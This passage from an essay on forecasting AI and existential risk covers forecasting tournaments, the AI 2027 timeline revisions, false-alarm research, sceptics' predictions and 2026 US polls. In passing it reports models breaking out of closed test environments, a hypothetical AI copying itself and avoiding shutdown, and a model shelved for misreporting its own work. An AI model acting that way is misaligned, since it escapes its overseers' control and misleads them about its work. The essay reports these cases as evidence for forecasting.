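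The experts were not a random sample of their professions. In comments on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers noted that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a major cause, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The form of the question may affect forecasts even more. When the institute asked members of the public for odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An institute employee thought the effect would be smaller among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject, but the tournament did not test this.

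*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests giving up single-number estimates of AI risk, because the uncertainty comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness. If a die has a star on one face, no star on two others, and three faces that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Stating both figures shows how much is unknown.

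Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion hardly changed participants' minds. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but ordinary ones for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. Karger and colleagues think participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when there was little chance that an outcome would embarrass them. That may be right, but the pattern could also arise without this bias, because a person who fears only superintelligence, and doesn't expect it for decades, has no reason to make unusual predictions about the next two years.

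### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the AI results surprised both groups. Three questions concerned scores on standard tests for AI models, called benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). Superforecasters had given the scores that models reached a 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% chance respectively, and experts had given them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. A fourth question was when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems did so in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. Across the four questions, superforecasters had given the actual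 outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the Olympiad figures give Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an earlier case in which forecasters also badly underestimated progress. In 2021, they expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely.

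Experts' forecasts about climate technology were less accurate than superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also expected far more carbon dioxide to be captured directly from the air than was, and the experts overestimated by more.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The questions favored these rules somewhat, because many of them asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking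 the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat trend extrapolation.

The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on extinction to trust, but the correlations between accuracy on these questions and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. Anyone who prefers the superforecasters because of their record has to account for their forecasts on AI, which were less accurate than the experts'. The experts' greater accuracy on AI is also limited evidence for their views on extinction, because a benchmark result is evidence about how fast AI improves, and the two sides disagree mostly about what a very capable AI would do. By the superforecasters' own answers, their median for extinction by 2100 would have risen only to about 1% even if faster progress had made them certain of AGI by 2070.

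The next large batch of questions can be checked in 2030. One is whether Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller follow-up on AI risk alone. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven were sceptical, most of the sceptics being superforecasters. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours over eight weeks and the typical worried participant 31. At the start, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25% and the sceptics' was 0.10%. At the end the figures were 20% and 0.12%. (The definition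 covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years.)

The discussion doesn't account for all of this small movement. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk. Adversarial collaborations fairly often fail to change minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of researchers who had taken part in them, only about 34% reported that anyone's beliefs had changed. Each group here could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed.

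The participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would shift their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. AI's near-term economic effects and its progress in many commonly discussed skills were weaker cruxes.

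The two groups agreed on some large questions. Both put the chance of "powerful AI", defined as AI better than people at more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thought, at about 90% by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. They differed mainly on speed. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes and the worried group from what happened to other large mammals after humans arrived, and benchmark results cannot settle which starting point is right.

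### Dates for AGI, and machines that forecast

Forecasts of capability are easier to check than forecasts of extinction if someone defines the capability beforehand. For the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel considered a commercially available AI that could outperform 90% of human professionals, judged by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It would have to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question counts as answered when more than half the panel agree that such a system exists.

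The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100, with a median year of 2050 if it did happen. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047. News reports could easily leave out the condition. A forecaster who held both of the experts' medians would give the milestone a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance by 2050, and wouldn't give it a 50% chance until some time between 2050 and 2065. The spread is also wide, with experts putting a quarter of the conditional probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065. Individual forecasters also change their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that two of the researchers behind *AI 2027* moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

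One of the panel's short-range forecasts was nearly reached before the survey closed. METR measures an AI's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, counted in the hours a human expert would need. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8 METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert also gave 2030 for tasks of eight hours, which looks late now that AI agents often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Repeated errors in the same direction are a reason to expect other milestones somewhat sooner than the panel does. They don't show how much sooner, because the panel's definition of AGI covers every desk job and METR's test covers only software.

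AI systems have become good forecasters. In summer 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calls statistically insignificant. Four professionals still ranked above every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. In a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, found bots in first, fourth and fifth place in August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete with the best people. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems held the top two places when the contest ended in September.

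The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar result on its own test. In July 2026, it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, although it had last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. All these contests use questions that can be resolved soon. The 297 questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 round, for example, concerned events due within months. Doing well on them doesn't show how well a bot can forecast events in 2050, and those forecasts can't be checked until then.

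### What safe years can show

Suppose a listener is evenly divided between a pessimistic view like Hubinger's, with a 10% chance of human extinction in the next ten years, and a sceptical view that puts it at 0.1%. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of surviving the first five years is √0.9, or 94.87%, on the pessimistic view and √0.999, or 99.95%, on the sceptical one. After five safe years, the probability that the pessimistic view is correct is

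0.9487 / (0.9487 + 0.9995) ≈ 0.487.

The listener's estimate has fallen from 50% to 48.7%. Another five safe years would lower it to 47.4%, and reaching 5% at this rate would take about 280 years of survival.

Confident forecasts are much easier to refute. A forecast that extinction is certain by 2030 will be proved wrong if humanity survives past that date. If the forecast had been 90%, a listener who first thought it and the sceptical view equally likely to be right would then give it only about a 9% chance of being right.

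Brier scores for extinction forecasts will always favor the lowest probability, because people can only calculate them if extinction hasn't happened. A 0.1% forecast will score 0.000001 and a 10% forecast 0.01, even if the true risk was 10% and humanity was lucky. Forecasts of lesser disasters and of abundance can be checked whether or not they come true. For instance, if Kurzweil is right about longevity escape velocity in the early 2030s, the effect should be visible in death rates.

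Events short of extinction can separate the two views sooner if the two sides give those events different probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried participant who puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. The participant's estimate falls to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. Finding events that would change both sides' estimates is hard. In the collaboration, the worried group cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal new technologies or an AI actually seeking power in harmful ways. Tests for dangerous abilities mattered to both. In 2026, Samuel Marks of Anthropic described cases in which models broke out of closed test environments. These cases are evidence of that kind, though an AI that copied itself and resisted shutdown would be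 stronger evidence.

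## What missed and revised predictions do to credibility

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen by its forecast date, the forecaster may have been wrong, may have correctly judged the disaster possible but unlikely, or may have given a warning that led people to prevent it. Only an error should reduce the forecaster's credibility, and the missed date alone doesn't show which of these happened.

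An event that a forecaster correctly gives a 10% chance will fail to happen nine times out of ten. A forecaster who issues ten such warnings about unrelated dangers has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of never seeing one come true. Some warnings are still worth heeding, even though most of them turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose salting a town's roads costs $1,000 a night and a freeze on unsalted roads costs $6,000. Over five nights, each with a 20% chance of a freeze, salting every night costs $5,000, while doing nothing costs $6,000 on average. The town should salt every night, although on average four of the five warnings will be false alarms.

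Anyone who credits a warning with preventing a disaster needs evidence about the hazard itself. Chemists warned in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and scientists have since measured falling chlorine levels in the upper atmosphere. The fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000 is harder to judge. Programmers spent years repairing old software, but countries that repaired much less also had few failures, so people still disagree about how large the danger was.

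### Evidence from weather warnings

The false-alarm effect is people's tendency to respond less to warnings after earlier ones proved false. Much of the evidence comes from research on weather warnings, which are frequent and can soon be checked against the outcome. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the share of local warnings that had been false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher. They controlled for tornado frequency and strength and for how far in advance warnings came, as Lim, Liu and Egnoto note in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). Simmons and Sutter had no data on what people did when they heard a warning, so something else about places with many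 false alarms could explain the extra deaths.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 residents about what they had done, within a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. The response rate averaged only 11%. In their regression, a county false alarm rate ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds that a resident had taken any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering compared with doing nothing. But people's own impressions of how often false alarms occurred did not predict what they did, and nearly two-thirds thought their area had few or none. It's hard to see how people could learn distrust from false alarms they hadn't noticed, and Trainor and colleagues accept that part of the explanation is missing.

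Lim and colleagues found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. On average, about 87% of the tornado warnings in respondents' counties had been false, but respondents guessed 39%. The true share did not predict whether they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. When asked to imagine a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, and 38% said they would second-guess it. Respondents may have overstated how careful they are.

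An experiment can isolate the effect of false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, gave participants a night-time temperature forecast and a computer's advice on whether to salt a town's roads. There were 354 participants, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. At the normal threshold, 29 of the computer's 45 recommendations to salt (64%) were needless. At a more cautious threshold, 38 of 56 (68%) were needless. Participants who received the more cautious advice trusted it less and followed it less often. LeClerc and Joslyn considered this effect moderate, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). However, lowering the share of false alarms did not significantly improve compliance, and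 Lim and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence against a false-alarm effect.

Warnings worked better in this experiment when they included the probability of freezing. That makes sense, because a night that stays above freezing contradicts "it will freeze tonight" but not "there is a 30% chance of freezing tonight".

People also distinguish between kinds of false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked what the term meant, 41% described a reasonable prediction that did not come true, while 35% described a warning issued without good cause, and a few of those said the forecasters had lied. An example of the second kind is the dam-warning siren in Carnation, Washington, which has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident told Nautilus that if it sounded again, she would wait "to try to figure out whether it was real". Someone who thinks AI companies warn of extinction to raise money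 will probably see a missed AI forecast as a warning without good cause, while someone who trusts the speaker may see it as an honest estimate. The weather studies can't show how large the effect would be for AI, because they concern frequent warnings about a familiar danger, and nobody has experienced human extinction.

### Forecasts that outlived their deadlines

Climate change is a closer comparison. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of them had passed their dates and all 48 had been wrong, according to a press release from the researchers' university, Carnegie Mellon (*The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts*, 2021).

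Failed predictions of the end of the world are weaker evidence against forecasters than other failed predictions, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. But people would survive to record a collapse of ecosystems or farming. If all 48 failed forecasts had described events of that kind, each with an independent 10% chance of happening, the probability of 48 misses would have been about 0.6%. Many of the forecasters claimed much more than 10%. About 43% of the 79 predictions mentioned no uncertainty about the date, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich described some of his as having "near certainty". Forecasts made before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years away on average, and later ones put it 21 years away, although only 11 of the 79 belong to the earlier group. Experts in early AI surveys likewise always predicted that AGI was 15 to 25 years away.

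Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, while other people mentioned it in fewer than half. Forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had fewer online search results, so people are more likely to come across the overconfident ones and may judge a whole field by them. The headline that turned Coxon's warning and Hubinger's estimate into a 10% chance of death by 2030 could lead people to judge AI research this way.

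Rode and Fischbeck measured online visibility, not trust. Fischbeck said that after many failures "I may be unwilling to take future forecasts seriously", which is a plausible guess about how people react, but the study did not test it. Some of the warnings were conditional. Prince Charles warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" if people did not act, so a fair assessment must consider whether they did. But he repeated the warning with a new deadline after the first expired, which is harder to defend. Rode and Fischbeck advise scientists to make smaller, shorter-term predictions first, so that people have a record to judge them by.

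Early AI researchers made similar mistakes. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. Britain then cut support for AI research at all but a few universities, and American military funders became more reluctant to pay for open-ended work. Simon's deadline was still twelve years away, so the funders were reacting to disappointing results, not to the failure of his forecast. He was badly wrong about the date, but that was not evidence that machines would never do such work.

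### *AI 2027* and its changing dates

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its programming and then its research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. They wrote one ending in which the race continues and humanity is destroyed, and another in which people slow down and keep control. They called the scenario their "best guess" and said their goal was "predictive accuracy".

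*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI and had a good forecasting record. In a 2021 scenario, he correctly predicted models that reason step by step in writing, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the scenario's date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed.

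The title of AI 2027 suggested that its authors expected AGI in 2027. In November 2025, they added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year (the mode), and that their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving, had been somewhat later. A forecaster's mode and median can be years apart. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the remaining 48% spread thinly over later years. The mode would be 2027, but the cumulative probability wouldn't reach 50% until late 2029.

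Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published the history of two authors' medians for AGI:

| When they gave it | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
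| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When *AI 2027* came out, Eli Lifland thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive in 2031 or later. The scenario's title gave readers little hint of this. As late as August 2026, he said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors had tried to give what they thought most likely, but that "we could debate" whether this meant the median or the mode.

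In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that progress had been somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario and that his forecast for AGI was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of the AI industry, announced the change in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He had called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" when it came out, and he thought it helped companies raise money by making AGI look imminent. By Marcus's account, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been misled. Marcus also wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. That overstated their agreement, since a median of 2030 gives AGI close to an even chance of arriving by then.

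In January 2026, newspapers reported the later dates more widely. The Guardian's story, which the Irish Examiner ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Lifland and colleagues objected that several newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode with the output of a new model run at its median settings. They admitted that they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode prominently. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years since publication, and Lifland's by about three and a half. Lifland first pushed back his dates in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the group's forecasting model. The group had paid $500 to a critic who found mistakes in the model, but denied that the mistakes undermined their main conclusion.

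In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that its numerical measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of its other predictions were on schedule. A different way of averaging would have given 75% or 84%, but they thought it less informative. In July they raised the main estimate to 75% as more data came in.

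Their forecasts then moved earlier again. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates only slightly earlier.

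The largest change came on November 10, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All the authors now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the author who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

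They relied most on METR's investigation of Anthropic, described in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the combined test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old pace, and 80% of that is 0.72. Adding this to the old pace gives the 1.7-fold acceleration that the November update attributes to AI. Kokotajlo's forecasting model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%.

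This evidence is new and fairly direct but has weaknesses. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, and at 1.1 the part due to AI would be only about 8%. METR called the 80% a guess, and it removed from the public report the evidence that growth in computing power can't explain the acceleration. The update also used several other methods, including extrapolating from staff reports of their own productivity and from the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated. Most of these pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The methods share some assumptions and data, so their agreement is weaker support than if they were independent.

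The November update undercuts the claim that the original scenario's date was absurd, though it doesn't prove the scenario right, because 2027 has not happened yet. Marcus had written a year earlier that AGI "is NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term, and never was". That term ends in January 2029, and the AI Futures authors see a substantial chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything more than a year before then.

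### The debate about crying wolf

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus warned of a "boy-who-cried wolf situation", in which people who have heard too many predictions of imminent AGI ignore the warnings when it arrives. He quoted the writer Casey Mock, who considers the predictions of people who warn about AI "nearly without exception, wrong". Mock's verdict is too sweeping, since Kokotajlo got much right in 2021 and forecasters in general have badly underestimated AI's progress on tests. Marcus also blamed the warnings for persuading investors and officials that the technology was more powerful than it was. People could believe the warnings too readily now and then dismiss them later, but Marcus offers no measurement of either effect.

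Public attention in 2026 shows little sign of a false-alarm effect so far. Coxon's thread passed 100 million views less than a year after Marcus declared the doomsday postponed. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, according to the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group he founded. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, written after the January revision, attributed his continuing influence partly to his 2021 predictions. But people can pay attention to a warning without trusting it, and a harder test will come if 2027 ends without the events the authors now expect.

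A missed date would leave part of the argument intact. A delay of 10 years would matter a great deal for policy, but it wouldn't show that people could control a superintelligence once it existed. Marcus himself wants much more work on AI safety and thinks 10 or 20 years is "not a lot" of time for it.

### When revision is honest

A forecaster who expects to give a later date next month should already give it today, so a well-calibrated forecaster's revisions show no predictable drift, on average, toward earlier or later dates. Kokotajlo's dates pass this test over the long run, since they moved earlier until 2022, later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Lifland's moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the probability of all five going in the same direction would have been one in sixteen,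 so Lifland may have been adjusting too slowly to new evidence.

The size of the revisions also affects credibility. If a calibrated forecaster starts with probability *p* for an event, the squares of all later changes, including the final one to 0 or 1, should add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average. Someone who starts at 40% should expect a total of 0.24. If that person moves to 15% and then to 60%, the squares already add up to 0.0625 + 0.2025 = 0.265, and the largest change may be still to come. One such case could be chance, but the same excess over many questions would show that the forecaster overreacts to news. Kokotajlo's group has published enough dated forecasts for outsiders to attempt this calculation, although changes in the milestones they forecast make it harder.

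A good revision also gives a reason that other people can check and keeps the old forecast public. The AI Futures team has done well on both. They published their old medians, including ones that look bad now, and named the evidence that changed their minds in November. They were less successful at explaining why their model had failed to predict the acceleration. They considered several reasons in the November update but could not reach a firm conclusion. They also published quickly and acknowledged that the modelling might contain mistakes. Prince Charles's replacement deadlines are a clearer sign of unreliability because, by Rode's account, he repeated the same prediction with only the date changed.

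The forecast applies only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, yet the authors want companies to pause or pace their work. If companies do so and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong. But if a company slows down only a little, the authors and their critics may disagree about whether the slowdown was "substantial". The authors could avoid that dispute by saying in advance how large a slowdown would count.

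### Confident sceptics and missed promises of abundance

Sceptics should have to meet the same standard. In May 2025, AFP reported Marcus's view that generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, was too flawed to be transformative (also published in The Star as *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down*, 2025). He gave no date and didn't define "transformative". That summer he wrote that he saw no evidence of AI outcompeting human scientists and technologists in anything but "menial work, like autocomplete for coding", and that he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models acted autonomously. Both descriptions went out of date in little over a year, as AI systems solved open problems in mathematics and completed software projects on their own that would take a skilled person a day or more.

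Another of Marcus's predictions may still prove right. He listed weaknesses such as false statements, poor planning and unreliable reasoning, and could not believe that developers would solve all of them within 24 to 36 months. That period ends in mid-2027 at the earliest. OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 partly because it misreported its own work, so at least one of the weaknesses persists. The prediction would have been more useful if he had said how to tell when each problem was solved.

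After Coxon's resignation, Marcus told readers in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) not to worry about extinction by 2030. Even if the risk of extinction over the decade were 10%, spread evenly, humanity would have an almost 97% chance of reaching 2030. Marcus will therefore probably be right about the date whether or not Hubinger is right about the risk. A better reason to take his scepticism seriously is his argument, which doesn't depend on the date, that nobody has carefully explained how a hostile superintelligence would kill every person.

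*My AI Predictions for 2027*, a blog post by another sceptic, lists forecasts for the end of that year, which will make it easier to check who was right. It predicts, among other things, that nothing particularly scary will happen and that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". The author published the forecasts in advance because a correct one otherwise "doesn't count". If METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, the prediction about self-improvement is already in doubt, although people could disagree about what "meaningfully" means.

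Missed predictions also make promises of abundance less credible. In 2019, Musk said that Tesla would "for sure" have more than a million self-driving taxis on the road the following year, but it did not. His expectation that work will become optional in ten to twenty years may rest on better evidence, but people have good reason to discount the date.

Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%, using its own more precise definition. It gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but said a more exact one, with intermediate steps that people could check sooner, would have been better. In June 2026, Amodei estimated that the full list of capabilities was probably a year or two away, which implies a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. If he is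 right, Anthropic's prediction will have been off by a few months to more than a year, a much smaller error than Simon's.

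## What the public believes and what it does about it

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity, but few name AI among the issues that matter most to them. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A person may think a disaster possible, worry about it, rank it above other problems (researchers call this rank the issue's salience), or act on it, such as by signing a petition or changing a vote. A person can do any of these without the others. For example, someone who expects their house to survive the year may still worry about fire.

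Answers varied widely across four American polls from 2026. In March, YouGov asked about the end of the human race without naming AI. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken from May 29 to June 3. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15, a few days after Coxon resigned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the results. Quinnipiac University published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on September 30.

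| Poll | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March | How concerned people are that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned, 45% not |
| The Argument, May to June | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| The Argument, May to June | Voters' two top issues | 6% included AI |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune, September | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
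| Quinnipiac University, September | How concerned people are that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned, 25% not |

### How the wording moves the totals

Hubinger, who puts the risk of extinction at more than 10% within a decade, could truthfully call it both unlikely and significant. That may be why 63% of Politico's respondents saw at least a moderate risk, while only 27% of voters in The Argument's earlier poll called extinction likely. Coxon resigned between the two polls, so news may explain part of the gap. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) goes further than Politico's figures support, because the poll asked how large the risk was, and a person can call a risk moderate without being terrified.

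Questions about concern tend to produce the highest totals. A commenter on the forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* argued that the wording "How concerned, if at all" probably biases the answers. The likely reason is that it suggests concern is the normal response. In a YouGov survey (2026) at the start of April, 1,099 people could tick any words that described their feelings about advances in AI. Only 47% ticked "concerned", and 54% ticked "cautious". This question was about AI in general, so it isn't a clean test of the commenter's point.

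Naming AI in the question probably also increases the share of people who say they are worried. In March, 41% of respondents worried about "a technology" ending the human race, 32 points below Quinnipiac's September figure for AI, although six months of news between the polls may explain some of the gap. Far more of the March respondents worried about technology's effect on misinformation (84%) and personal privacy (83%).

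Offering a middle option can change the result even more. Quinnipiac asked whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, and 53% said harm and 34% said good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) asked about society in general and let people answer that AI does equal amounts of both. 52% chose that answer, 39% said harm and 9% said good. A campaigner could give quite different impressions of public opinion depending on which poll they quoted.

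Answers about extinction from AI also need to be compared with answers about other causes. In an earlier YouGov poll that listed nine possible causes of human extinction, 44% of Americans called AI at least somewhat likely to cause it, while 70% said the same of nuclear weapons, 62% of an act of god and 25% of an alien invasion. Since a quarter of the public called extinction by aliens at least somewhat likely, The Argument's 27% for AI can't be read as a considered forecast. Some respondents probably mean only that they can imagine it happening.

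Polls about policy need the same care. Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing development, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing it for its benefits; 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Much of the support for a pause therefore seems to come from people who would accept a slowdown instead. The preference for a slower pace is more robust. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults on September 24 to 28, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly.

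### Parties and trends

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals were concerned about this in 2023 and 61% were in September 2026. The share of conservatives who were concerned barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The two groups were about equally worried in 2023, so the concern is not inherently left-wing. President Trump has played down the risk, and conservatives may be following his lead, but two polls three years apart can't show why only liberals became more worried.

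The divide is narrower in Politico's poll, where 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. Landymore notes that the two groups were equally likely to call it almost certain. The gap is wider when people rate how serious AI's risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered them very serious.

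Unease about AI was growing before Coxon resigned. In August, McClain and Park (2026) reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that concern had been rising for years and was still rising among young adults, who worry about their jobs. Gallup found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36% in 2025 to 47% in 2026, the largest rise of any age group. But Quinnipiac's figures on harm in daily life hardly changed between March and September, despite warnings in between that AI might kill everyone.

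### What people hope to gain

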